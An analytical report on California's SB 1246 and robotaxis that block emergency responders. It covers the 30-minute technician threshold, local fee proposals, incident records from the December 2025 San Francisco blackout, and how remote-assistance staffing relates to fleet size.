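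The people who discussed the 30-minute limit in July worried that it was too short. Sarah Boot of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said of the penalty, "We understand that. We accept that," but she wanted an exemption for companies that sent help immediately and were delayed by traffic or a closed road. Waymo's representative opposed the bill unless it was amended, for the reasons given above. Assemblymember Blanca Rubio asked about flexibility because, in Los Angeles, "everything's forty minutes away even if it's four miles".

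Boot's remark is the clearest evidence that the industry accepted the 30-minute threshold in principle while still opposing the bill. The final law includes part of what she asked for. A judge may take such delays into account, but companies get no automatic exemption.

Cortese told Rubio, a legislator who thought the limit might be too strict, that companies would not face the penalty merely because a technician took more than 30 minutes to arrive. The car also had to be interfering with responders, who might be trying to free someone trapped inside it. His answer also partly answers the complaint that the limit is too lenient. The threshold determines when a city can seek the larger penalty. It does not make a 29-minute obstruction acceptable, because companies must still send a technician immediately and the DMV's guidelines may set a much shorter response time. However, a fire crew could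 still wait 25 minutes for a technician who left promptly.

Cortese also said that "this isn't something that somebody's running a timer on". But crews and dispatchers will need to record when an official asks for a technician and when the obstruction ends, because a city must prove both times to win the $10,000 penalty.

Cortese said at the same hearing that he had once preferred requiring companies to notify emergency dispatchers immediately. He called that approach "a much cleaner and more elegant solution" and said he had dropped it by agreement with the bill's opponents. The final law requires companies to notify dispatchers only of fleetwide failures. If it also required them to report a single stuck car, a dispatcher could send a fire engine down another street, or request a technician before the engine arrived, which would start the 30 minutes earlier.

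### The League of California Cities and the cost to taxpayers

The League of California Cities supported the bill mainly because it did not want local governments to provide roadside service for the companies. Its lobbyist, Damon Conklin, argued in August that the bill would ensure that taxpayers "do not bear the costs of moving AVs". He said the penalty would apply when a car blocked responders for more than 30 minutes, but did not mention that the 30 minutes begin with an official's request. He also did not say whether he thought the period was too long.

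The law partly supports his argument. A company must now provide a technician or a tow truck, and it will presumably pay for them. If they arrive quickly, fewer police and parking officers will have to move the company's cars. But SB 1246 does not require a company to reimburse a city for the time city workers spend on a stuck car, and cities can recover money only by suing.

The 30-minute threshold can work against a city that solves the problem itself. If a police officer asks for a technician, gives up waiting after 20 minutes and drives the robotaxi away, the company avoids the $10,000 penalty. The city could seek up to $5,000 if the company was slow to send a technician, but if the technician was still on the way, the city would bear the cost of the officer's time.

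In support of the bill, Cortese's office cited an August 2025 incident in which a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City. A Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. Under SB 1246, whether the county had a claim in such a case could depend on a minute or two, and on when someone asked for a technician.

### San Francisco's view of the state law

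The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, whose board consists of the city's supervisors, plans and funds transportation in the city. It has long been skeptical of robotaxis. In January 2023 it asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout San Francisco. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) quotes the authority's warning that unplanned stops lasted from minutes to hours. The CPUC nevertheless let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in 2023.

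The authority's October 2026 article about SB 1246 is much milder. It says the law holds companies accountable and correctly explains that the 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, but it takes no position on whether 30 minutes is the right length. It also lists fines separately from cities' power to take legal action, although a city has to sue to obtain a penalty. The authority scheduled a November 10 staff update for its board about SB 1246 and a law on funding for a downtown rail extension.

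### The proposal for a local charge

ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported on July 11 that Supervisor Connie Chan was preparing city legislation to identify the safety risks that faulty driverless cars create and to set up a "cost recovery fee". A company would owe the fee when one of its cars caused a false emergency report or impeded an emergency response.

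Chan didn't mention a minimum time in her statement. The charge she described could apply to a robotaxi that held up a fire engine for five minutes, far less than the state's 30-minute threshold. It could also apply when nothing was blocked, for example if a company's staff called 911 about an unresponsive passenger who turned out to be asleep.

The headline called the charge a fine, but a cost recovery fee works differently. A fine is meant to punish or deter, so it can exceed the cost of the incident. A cost recovery fee would repay the city for expenses such as a crew's time. Such a fee would address the League's concern about taxpayers more directly than the state law does, though the amount for a short delay might be small.

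"Anytime we are blocked by any autonomous vehicle that matters," said Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department, who did not comment on the fee itself in the report. Officers had written 31 internal reports on incidents with driverless cars. A deputy chief collects these reports and discusses them with the companies. Crews drive around a stopped robotaxi if there is room. Sometimes an engine ends up nose to nose with a Waymo that stopped when it detected the siren. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

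Mayor Daniel Lurie said the companies "need to do better", but he also said they had improved over the previous two years and were always working with the city. He did not endorse Chan's fee. The report quoted no police officials.

Ten days earlier, Hoover had given legislators an even more favorable account, saying that San Francisco police and fire officials had told a recent Assembly hearing that companies were working very well with them and that things were improving. He voted against SB 1246 partly for that reason. Cortese replied that testimony at his own committee's informational hearing, which his office had described in *Senator Dave Cortese Puts Autonomous Vehicle Industry on Notice* (2026), was consistent with the bill. Neither legislator was a neutral source on what witnesses said. Their accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a deputy chief who meets the companies regularly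 may see progress while some crews still encounter cars that won't move.

In July, Chan's office said the city attorney was drafting the measure, which would go to the Board of Supervisors in the coming months. The office hoped it would take effect before the end of 2026, about a year and a half before SB 1246.

### Whether state law leaves room for it

A local fine for blocking a fire engine would probably face a strong legal challenge. Section 21 of the Vehicle Code prevents cities from making their own rules on matters the code covers, including local fines and fees for violations, unless the code expressly allows them to. SB 1246 adds its duties and penalties to that code. The bill preserves cities' existing enforcement powers, but that does not authorize new ones.

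The bill's history also weakens the case for a local fine. The Legislature removed both city-imposed penalties and the fines for shorter obstructions from the bill, so a company could argue that San Francisco was trying to restore what the state had rejected. Cortese said at the July hearing that the DMV "has occupied that space" and that cities could not regulate commercial driverless cars as they do other vehicles, for example by setting up taxi stands.

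Chan's choice of a fee might help, because the city could say it was recovering the cost of a service rather than punishing a traffic violation. This argument seems most persuasive for false emergency reports, which SB 1246 does not address. It is weaker for obstructions, because the same event could bring both a state penalty and a local fee, and section 21 covers fees as well as fines. The city would also need to keep the charge close to its actual costs, or a court might treat it as a tax requiring voter approval.

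San Francisco has other options in the meantime. AB 1777 lets police officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, which can lead to action by the DMV but not to a fine. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) points out that city attorneys can already prosecute violations connected with commercial passenger trips, some of which carry fines of $1,000 to $5,000. The committee's staff considered these options "robust". They may be less robust when a robotaxi is empty, because a prosecutor would have to connect the violation with the transportation of a passenger.

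### San Diego and other cities

On September 14, while SB 1246 was awaiting the governor's signature, San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution on driverless cars. According to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026), it urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how such cars can operate. The resolution could not itself restrict Waymo.

Councilmembers Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert led the campaign. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) announced that transportation workers, labor leaders and community advocates would join them at an event before the vote. Emergency response was part of the debate, and Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) noted that robotaxis had recently made headlines for impeding first responders. The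 presence of transportation workers suggests that jobs were also a concern, as in Sacramento, and getting technicians to robotaxis faster would not address it.

*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported on November 18 that San Diego transportation officials still wanted greater local control after the signing of SB 1246. They spoke after California barred Waymo from freeways and an incident occurred at a San Diego trolley station. SB 1246's $10,000 penalty would not cover a robotaxi that only delayed a trolley.

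Cortese's Senate Bill 915 of 2024 would have given cities what San Diego's council wants by requiring a robotaxi service to get local authorization before operating in a city. The Assembly Transportation Committee did not advance the bill. At the July hearing on SB 1246, Cortese said it was "unfortunate" that cities lacked local control and described the new bill as an attempt to do what was possible within state law.

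The industry responds that the state should apply one set of rules everywhere. Boot made this argument in July against letting cities enforce DMV permits, and it is stronger against local authorization. A robotaxi trip can cross several city limits, and a company could lose access to part of a region because one council voted no. But cities already regulate conventional taxis, and their police and fire departments have to deal with stranded robotaxis whether or not the city wanted the service.

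Other large cities were less visible in the debate over SB 1246. Los Angeles, San Jose and Sacramento are not on the Assembly's June or July lists of supporters and opponents, and nobody spoke for them when the committees invited comments in April, June and July. Cortese represents San Jose in the Senate, but he spoke as the bill's author. In Southern California, the best-known endorsement came from David Green of SEIU 721, a union whose members include Los Angeles city and county workers. He said the bill would give first responders "the authority they need when every second matters". The bill gives them the authority to demand help, but not the direct control over every car that firefighters had requested.

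### Where responders and cities agree, and what they still want

Firefighters, the League and San Francisco's officials all think companies should deal with their own stranded cars. SB 1246 reflects this view by requiring technicians. None of these groups has asked to return to the system in which a city worker might have to move a car because the company sent nobody.

They still want different things for the first 30 minutes. An override would let a firefighter move a car almost immediately, but it would also put public workers back in the role the League wants them to avoid. Chan's fee would at least pay the city for that work. Neither proposal would require changing the 30-minute threshold, but an override would make the threshold matter less, because a crew that could move the car in two minutes would not need to wait for a technician.

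Local authorization would give a city bargaining power, though it would not free a blocked fire engine by itself. For example, a council could refuse permission unless a company had enough technicians to reach any downtown street in ten minutes, and could withdraw permission if the company didn't provide them. Under SB 1246, a city has no such power and must rely on the DMV's guidelines.

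## Incident records and the 30-minute threshold

No obstruction on public record would clearly have led to the $10,000 penalty if SB 1246 had been in force. The closest case occurred during San Francisco's power outage of December 20, 2025, when a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In the other cases, the car moved sooner, no emergency crew was waiting, or there is no record that anyone asked for a technician. Often the public doesn't know how long the car stayed.

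The table applies the law to the best-documented cases from August 2025 to July 2026. The law doesn't cover the Austin case, which happened outside California, so the table compares that case only with the 30-minute threshold.

| Incident | Duration | Were responders blocked? | Did anyone ask for a technician? | $10,000 penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass fire near Redwood City, August 2025 | About 30 minutes, start unclear | An officer had to move the car during a road closure | No record of it | Probably not |
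| Substation fire, San Francisco outage | Unknown | Yes | No record of it; firefighters moved the car | No |
| Ambulance, San Francisco outage | 40-minute delay | Yes | City staff asked Waymo to move the car | Possibly |
| Grant Avenue fire, San Francisco outage | At least 10 minutes | Yes | A dispatcher called but was on hold | Unknown |
| Transit vehicle, San Francisco outage | 41-minute delay | No | No record of it | Probably not |
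| Hollywood fire scene, December 2025 | About 10 minutes | Not reported | No record of it | No |
| Austin shooting, March 2026 | Under 3 minutes | Yes, an ambulance | No; an officer moved the car | No |
| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | About 2 hours | Not reported | Unclear | Probably not |

### Why Waymo's cars stopped during the outage

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the intersection for the answer. Waymo (2026) wrote in a January filing to the CPUC that the answer usually comes promptly. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind, which left some cars waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

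Most of these cars still worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. Sending more technicians would have done little to help cars that only needed confirmation from a remote assistant.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. The company can now also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Both changes should help in another blackout but may not help when cars stop for other reasons.

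Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. SFMTA gave the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it filed with the CPUC on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. According to that filing, firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the substation soon after 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the company at about 3 p.m. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

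### 1,593 stops, not 1,500 cars

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo operated 829 cars in the area during those hours, an average of almost two stops per car.

Several accounts nevertheless give the number of stops as the number of cars. Senator Dave Cortese's office wrote that the outage reportedly stalled "approximately 1,500 Waymo vehicles", and SFCTA wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports nearly 1,600 frozen Waymos. Conklin, writing for the League of California Cities, correctly said that vehicles stalled "over 1,500 times".

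Even the correct number is a poor measure of blocked streets. According to Waymo, it includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The company also said it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help it received. A car that blocked an intersection for two hours counts once, the same as a car that hesitated for two minutes.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, which works out to about 63 retrievals and matches the figure SFCTA reported after a March 2026 hearing of the Board of Supervisors' land use committee. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders recorded moving one, and thought the true number was higher.

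The city's records contain far fewer incidents than Waymo's data. SFMTA identified 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came through 311, the city's non-emergency line, and about a fifth mentioned emergency services.

Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking the city's transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. A delayed bus would not normally bring the $10,000 penalty, but the statute covers an obstruction "during" an emergency event, and a citywide blackout could count as one. A city attorney could therefore argue that any car blocking a street that evening qualified, as long as an official had asked for a technician. If a court agreed, the possible penalties in a disaster would far outnumber the blocked fire engines.

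### Three emergency responses

Fire department dispatch records from the outage show that Waymo cars impeded three responses. The first was at the substation, where firefighters had to move a car so that other units could get in, which took them away from their normal duties. SFMTA's account doesn't mention a request to Waymo or give the length of the delay. The 30-minute period starts only when a crew asks for a technician, so it may not have begun in this case.

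The ambulance delay is the strongest candidate for a penalty. The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and asked the company to move the car. They called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. SFMTA gives the total delay as 40 minutes but does not say when the car left.

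If the 5:28 call started the 30 minutes, the city could have sought the penalty for an obstruction that lasted beyond 5:58. The ambulance must have met the car between 5:14 and 5:28, so a continuous 40-minute delay would have ended between 5:54 and 6:08. The delay would have lasted beyond 5:58 if the ambulance met the car after 5:18. That is plausible because the crew needed some time to drive there, but the city would have to prove it. The case would be weaker if the crew had turned around and spent part of the 40 minutes on a detour.

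Waymo could also argue that a request to move a car is not a request for a technician. If only the second call counted, the 30 minutes would have started at 5:55, and the ambulance would have gotten through long before they ended. The same delay could cost the company up to $10,000 or nothing, depending on what the caller asked for at 5:28, so dispatchers will have good reason to use the word "technician".

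The third response was to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The fire department sent crews at 5:32 p.m., and the first arrived in four minutes. At 5:32 and again at 5:37, the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car still completely blocked Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street and held up another fire unit. Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43 to have the car removed, and one dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

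SFMTA's account of the incident ends there. The 30 minutes would have run from the 5:43 call, so the penalty would have applied only if the car had stayed past 6:13. The two warnings to avoid the area would not have counted as the start, although Waymo learned of the fire from them 11 minutes before the call.

### Does a caller on hold count as making a request?

SB 1246 does not specify whether the 30 minutes include time an official spends waiting for the company to answer the phone. The period starts when an official "requests" a technician, but the company's duty to send one begins on "receiving" a request. A city could argue that legislators chose different words on purpose, so the clock starts when the official calls, even if no one answers. A company could reply that an official waiting on hold has not yet made a request.

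The company's reading is closer to ordinary usage, but it would let a company delay the deadline by not answering its phone. A judge might be reluctant to accept that, especially since the company would also be breaking the 30-second telephone rule.

That rule was not yet in force during the outage. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, a large majority of it on hold by SFMTA's estimate. One call lasted 53 minutes. If a car had blocked a fire engine throughout that call, a city could have claimed that the car passed the threshold 23 minutes before the call ended. Under the company's reading, the 30 minutes might have started only when someone picked up. SFMTA doesn't connect the call to a particular car, so the call cannot be added to the list of likely penalties.

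The other 30 calls averaged less than three and a half minutes. Some callers may have given up, so the average may make the service look better than it was. Before the outage, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

The 30-second rule should make long waits rarer, but the Legislature could have removed the doubt by starting the clock when the official places the call. Until a court decides, an official at the scene can try the car's voice device. Dispatchers might also request a technician in writing by adding the request to a geofencing message. From July 2028 companies must acknowledge those messages within two minutes, so the dispatcher would have a record of when the company received the request. But a company could dispute whether a written request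 counts, because GovBuddy's copy of the statute says officials "may" use the telephone line or the voice device.

### The grass fire near Redwood City

On August 30, 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 that closed the freeway in both directions. Highway Patrol officers sent southbound drivers back the wrong way to the nearest exit. A Waymo car with one passenger tried to continue south, then pulled onto the shoulder, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. An officer called Waymo, got permission to drive the car, and moved it off the freeway to a parking lot. Waymo later arranged a private tow.

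The half hour that Cortese's office reported is a rounded figure, so it cannot show whether the car passed the threshold. The office also didn't say whether it counted from when the car got stuck, when an officer reached it or when someone called for help.

The 30-minute period may never have started, because Waymo was asking the police for help rather than the police asking Waymo. According to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, a Waymo employee called 911 after remote assistance failed and wanted officers to drive the car away. If the officer asked for a technician when he called Waymo, the period would have started then, and part of it had probably already passed.

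The type of trip could matter too, because the $10,000 penalty covers only commercial vehicles. Waymo said it did not offer rides to the public in that area, but did not say whether the passenger was an employee. If the car was on a test trip, the company could argue that the larger penalty did not apply.

The smaller penalty fits this case better. Waymo knew its car was stuck before it called 911, so SB 1246 would require it to send a technician immediately. A county could seek up to $5,000 if the company relied on the Highway Patrol instead.

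### Short delays and cars that officers move

A robotaxi can block an ambulance for far less than 30 minutes, as the Austin case shows. In March 2026 a Waymo car got in the way of an ambulance responding to a shooting. An officer spoke to Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch off the self-driving system and drove the car into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance crew looked for another route, and a spokesperson for the local emergency medical service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay had no "significant impact to patient care".

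The short delay did little harm there but might have done more if there had been no other route. At the Grant Avenue fire, the ten minutes on hold were more than twice the time the first crew took to arrive. SB 1246 would treat both delays the same way because neither reached 30 minutes.

Some interference also ends before anyone has time to ask for help. Witnesses told KABC that in December 2025 a Waymo car drove past flares into a fire scene in Hollywood, stayed for about ten minutes, then turned around and left (*Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood*, 2025). A technician would probably have arrived after the car had left.

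TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which responders took control of a Waymo car and moved it themselves. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that the city's emergency responders have moved "many stalled autonomous vehicles" using the cars' own controls.

San Francisco firefighters usually begin with hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may let the firefighters drive it. Nobody requests a technician in these steps, so a fire department that keeps following them will rarely start the 30-minute period.

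Crews cannot drive away a car that has no steering wheel or pedals. SFMTA warned that vehicles firefighters cannot move without a tow could have much greater effects on safety and traffic, especially if many stopped at once. More obstructions might therefore last beyond 30 minutes as fleets of these cars grow.

### Two hours without a penalty

The longest obstruction in the table might not incur the larger penalty. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo cars blocked intersections in the crowds. Several ran out of battery power. The city's emergency management department wrote that clearing the stalled cars took two hours, according to The Star.

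This happened three days after the 30-second telephone rule took effect. Waymo had an employee in the city's emergency operations center, and the fire chief said the company also had a team that could drive stuck cars. But tow trucks could not get through the traffic, so fast communication and nearby staff were not enough, at least for cars with dead batteries.

News accounts describe drivers who waited more than three hours but do not mention a blocked fire engine or ambulance. The $10,000 penalty applies only if a robotaxi interferes with an emergency or police operation, and a planned fireworks show is not a sudden and unexpected event. If an ambulance had needed to use one of those streets, Waymo could have asked the judge to consider the traffic. The city could have answered that Waymo's cars were part of that traffic, since the company admitted that they "contributed to congestion".

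### Missing durations and the quarterly data

These cases are not a representative sample, because reporters notice dramatic incidents and cities often fail to record ordinary ones. On the day of the outage, 911 operators took about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department's calls rose by 58% over 24 hours. SFMTA said its staff had put helping people ahead of writing reports. An officer who moves a robotaxi during an emergency may never record when it started blocking the way.

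This gap dates back to at least 2023, when officials complained in the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. Those incidents involved earlier vehicles and a company that has since lost its permits, so they are not good evidence of how often cars would exceed the threshold now.

Companies have better records than cities. The CPUC already collects data on stops of two minutes or longer, but Waymo treats its quarterly reports as confidential. Waymo released the December total voluntarily and said this did not waive its claim to keep other data private. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to tell supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The San Francisco Fire Department's internal reports might supply some of the missing data, but the department gave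 ABC7 San Francisco no durations.

Without this information, it is hard to tell whether the problem is getting better. A Waymo spokesperson told The New York Times that unusual incidents were becoming less frequent as the company grew. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that officials in San Francisco and Austin believe the cars' behavior in emergencies has gotten worse. Both could be right, because Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026. Incidents could have become rarer per mile while firefighters encountered more of them.

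The quarterly records that SB 1246 requires should show how often officials ask for a technician and how long one takes to arrive. To count violations, an outsider would also need to know, for each incident, when the official made the request, when the obstruction ended (which the technician's arrival time doesn't show) and whether it interfered with an emergency.

The DMV is only required to publish summary statistics, and an average could hide the cases that matter most. If technicians cleared 99 cars in ten minutes each and one car in 90 minutes, the average would be under 11 minutes. The department can decide the form of the companies' records, so it could ask for all three facts and publish the number of obstructions that lasted more than 30 minutes after a request.

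The reporting duty and the penalty both begin on July 1, 2028. It will therefore be difficult to tell whether the penalty made companies respond faster unless the CPUC or the companies release incident durations from before that date.

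## How remote assistance is staffed and how many vehicles one person can supervise

During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for remote help faster than the company's staff could answer them. Two months later, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In an experiment that California legislators cited, people monitored self-driving vehicles best when they had only five to seven to watch. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars and don't monitor them, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. More assistants would shorten a queue like the one in December, but they would do less for a fire crew that has already asked for a technician, because by then the car may need someone to come and move it.

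### What remote staff do at Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to an available assistant with the right certification, who then returns to a shared pool. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey lists tasks that range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Most exchanges take seconds, and the car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies.

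Waymo has also built a tool for moving a stopped car off a high-speed road. A member of its Event Response Team can prompt the car to drive onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training, and Waymo did not describe it as a way to clear city streets.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or backward, restart its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla said in its March 2026 letter that this avoids waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover the car by hand. The staff work in Palo Alto, California, and in Austin, where Tesla runs the service described in the letter. Tesla did not say how many remote staff it has.

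Zoox calls its assistants "tacticians". They work at several centers in the United States and can suggest a path to a robotaxi but cannot drive it. Zoox's letter gives no staff numbers either. When tacticians have too much work, the letter says, the company can call in more of them, move work to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Only the last of these measures also reduces the demand for help.

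Some problems need a person at the car. Waymo has a Roadside Assistance team, and on a 2024 version of its help page, it told riders that the team would reach a stopped car "within a few minutes". The Event Response Team arranges towing. Waymo also hires tow operators through an app called Honk, sometimes only to shut a door a passenger left open. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Pays Workers $22 To Close Doors on Stranded Robotaxis*, the job pays about $20 to $24, and the owner of one towing company in Inglewood does up to three a week. The cars may not drive with a door open, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* notes that future models may close their own doors.

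Police and firefighters also do some of this work. SFCTA reported that at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo agreed with city officials that it relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. Tesla's letter mentions field representatives who can recover a car, while Zoox's does not describe who goes to the scene.

### How many cars each Waymo assistant covers

The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes parked cars, which rarely need advice. The Assembly Transportation Committee cautioned in June that it was unclear how many of Waymo's cars were operating at any given time.

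Waymo's mileage allows a rough estimate of how many cars there are per assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet's driving at more than four million miles a week, which is about 23,800 miles every hour. If cars average 15 miles per hour, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for each of the 70 assistants. At 20 miles per hour, the estimate is 1,200 cars, or 17 per assistant. These averages include the quiet hours before dawn, so the load on a busy evening would be higher unless Waymo adds staff then. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which leaves fewer people for ordinary questions.

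Many cars are off the road even in the daytime. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 Waymo cars in one depot at 2:30 on a Wednesday afternoon. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, so up to a sixth of the local fleet was parked there. Some of the parked cars may have been new and not yet in service.

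Waymo's fleet has grown since the company gave the staffing figure. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo has not published a newer count of assistants. At the March hearing, it declined to tell supervisors its staffing ratio or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

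| Date | Fleet | Cars per assistant if 70 are on duty | Assistants needed for one per 43 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 43 | 70 |
| October 2026 | 4,000 | 57 | 93 |
| End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 114 | 186 |
| End of 2027 (planned) | 20,000 | 286 | 465 |

Waymo has probably hired more people, so the third column is not a forecast. But the company doesn't intend to add assistants in proportion to its fleet. It told Markey that requests per mile had fallen and would keep falling, and that "our staffing levels will change accordingly". That is reasonable on an ordinary day, because if cars request help half as often per mile, the same team can support twice as many miles. But in a blackout, cars across a district encounter dark traffic signals and request help at about the same time, so peak demand can grow with the fleet even while average requests per car fall.

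### The experiment behind the five-vehicle figure

The Assembly committee took its evidence on workload from *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025). The two researchers, from Coventry University in England, asked 24 people to act as remote operators. Each person completed four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine vehicles to monitor.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper from the same experiment, describes the task in detail. The vehicles were videos of simulated drives around Coventry, shown side by side on a 50-inch screen. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, a text message gave the reason, and a colored border showed the vehicle's rating of how serious the stop was. Most stops were harmless and lasted about 20 seconds on average. Roughly once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer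 stop that the researchers designed to make people want to intervene. For example, the vehicle might request help or stay stopped after the light turned green.

Participants had to pick out the stuck vehicles and assign them to a separate, imaginary operator, but never had to solve a vehicle's problem themselves. The researchers measured performance, perceived workload, decisions and situation awareness (how well a person understands what is going on).

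Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People could handle nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that vehicles didn't need.

The committee described nine vehicles as the most a person could handle before performance fell significantly. The experiment can't show where that point lies, because nobody monitored more than nine. It also can't show that a person could watch nine for a whole shift, since each trial lasted 15 minutes. Birrell himself was more modest in an article by Coventry University, saying that five vehicles were enough for efficient operations without overwhelming the operator.

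The second paper suggests that constant monitoring may add little when a car can detect that it is stuck. Participants sent help 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Their mistakes often came from impatience, as they were more likely to step in the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved passengers getting in or out.

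### Why answering requests is a different job

Someone who monitors cars has to divide their attention among all of them, even when nothing is wrong. A Waymo assistant handles one request at a time, so the workload depends on how often cars send requests and how long each one takes to answer. If an answer takes two minutes, 43 cars would keep one assistant constantly busy if each sent a request every 86 minutes. If an answer takes 20 seconds, each car would have to send a request about every 14 minutes to keep the assistant that busy. The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant therefore isn't enough to judge whether staffing is adequate.

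Outsiders can't tell how often Waymo's vehicles request remote help, because the company treats that frequency as a trade secret. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often remote staff intervene.

Assistants who wait for cars to request help may miss problems that a person monitoring the video might notice. For example, a car that stops on a fire hose may never send a request if its software classifies the stop as normal, and the company may learn of the problem only when a firefighter calls. The Coventry experiment is relevant to that risk, but it provides little evidence about how many requests an assistant can answer.

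Other recent research doesn't settle how many vehicles one person can supervise. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of studies on remote operation, reports that some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. It warns that remote staff can lose track of a situation, become overloaded and intervene too late, and argues that regulators should decide which remote jobs are appropriate before companies expand them.

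For a stopped car, the wait for an available assistant matters far more than the time a signal takes to travel, although debate about delay has often focused on signal time. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no study had found a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance.

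Waymo judges its remote assistants on both accuracy and handling time. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Pushing assistants to clear a backlog quickly might cause more errors like this.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose 70 assistants are on duty and each needs two minutes to clear a request. Together they clear 35 a minute. If cars send 100 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 65 every minute. After ten minutes, 650 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait almost 19 minutes for an answer.

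If demand falls to 20 requests a minute after the surge, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 15 a minute, so they need another 43 minutes to clear it.

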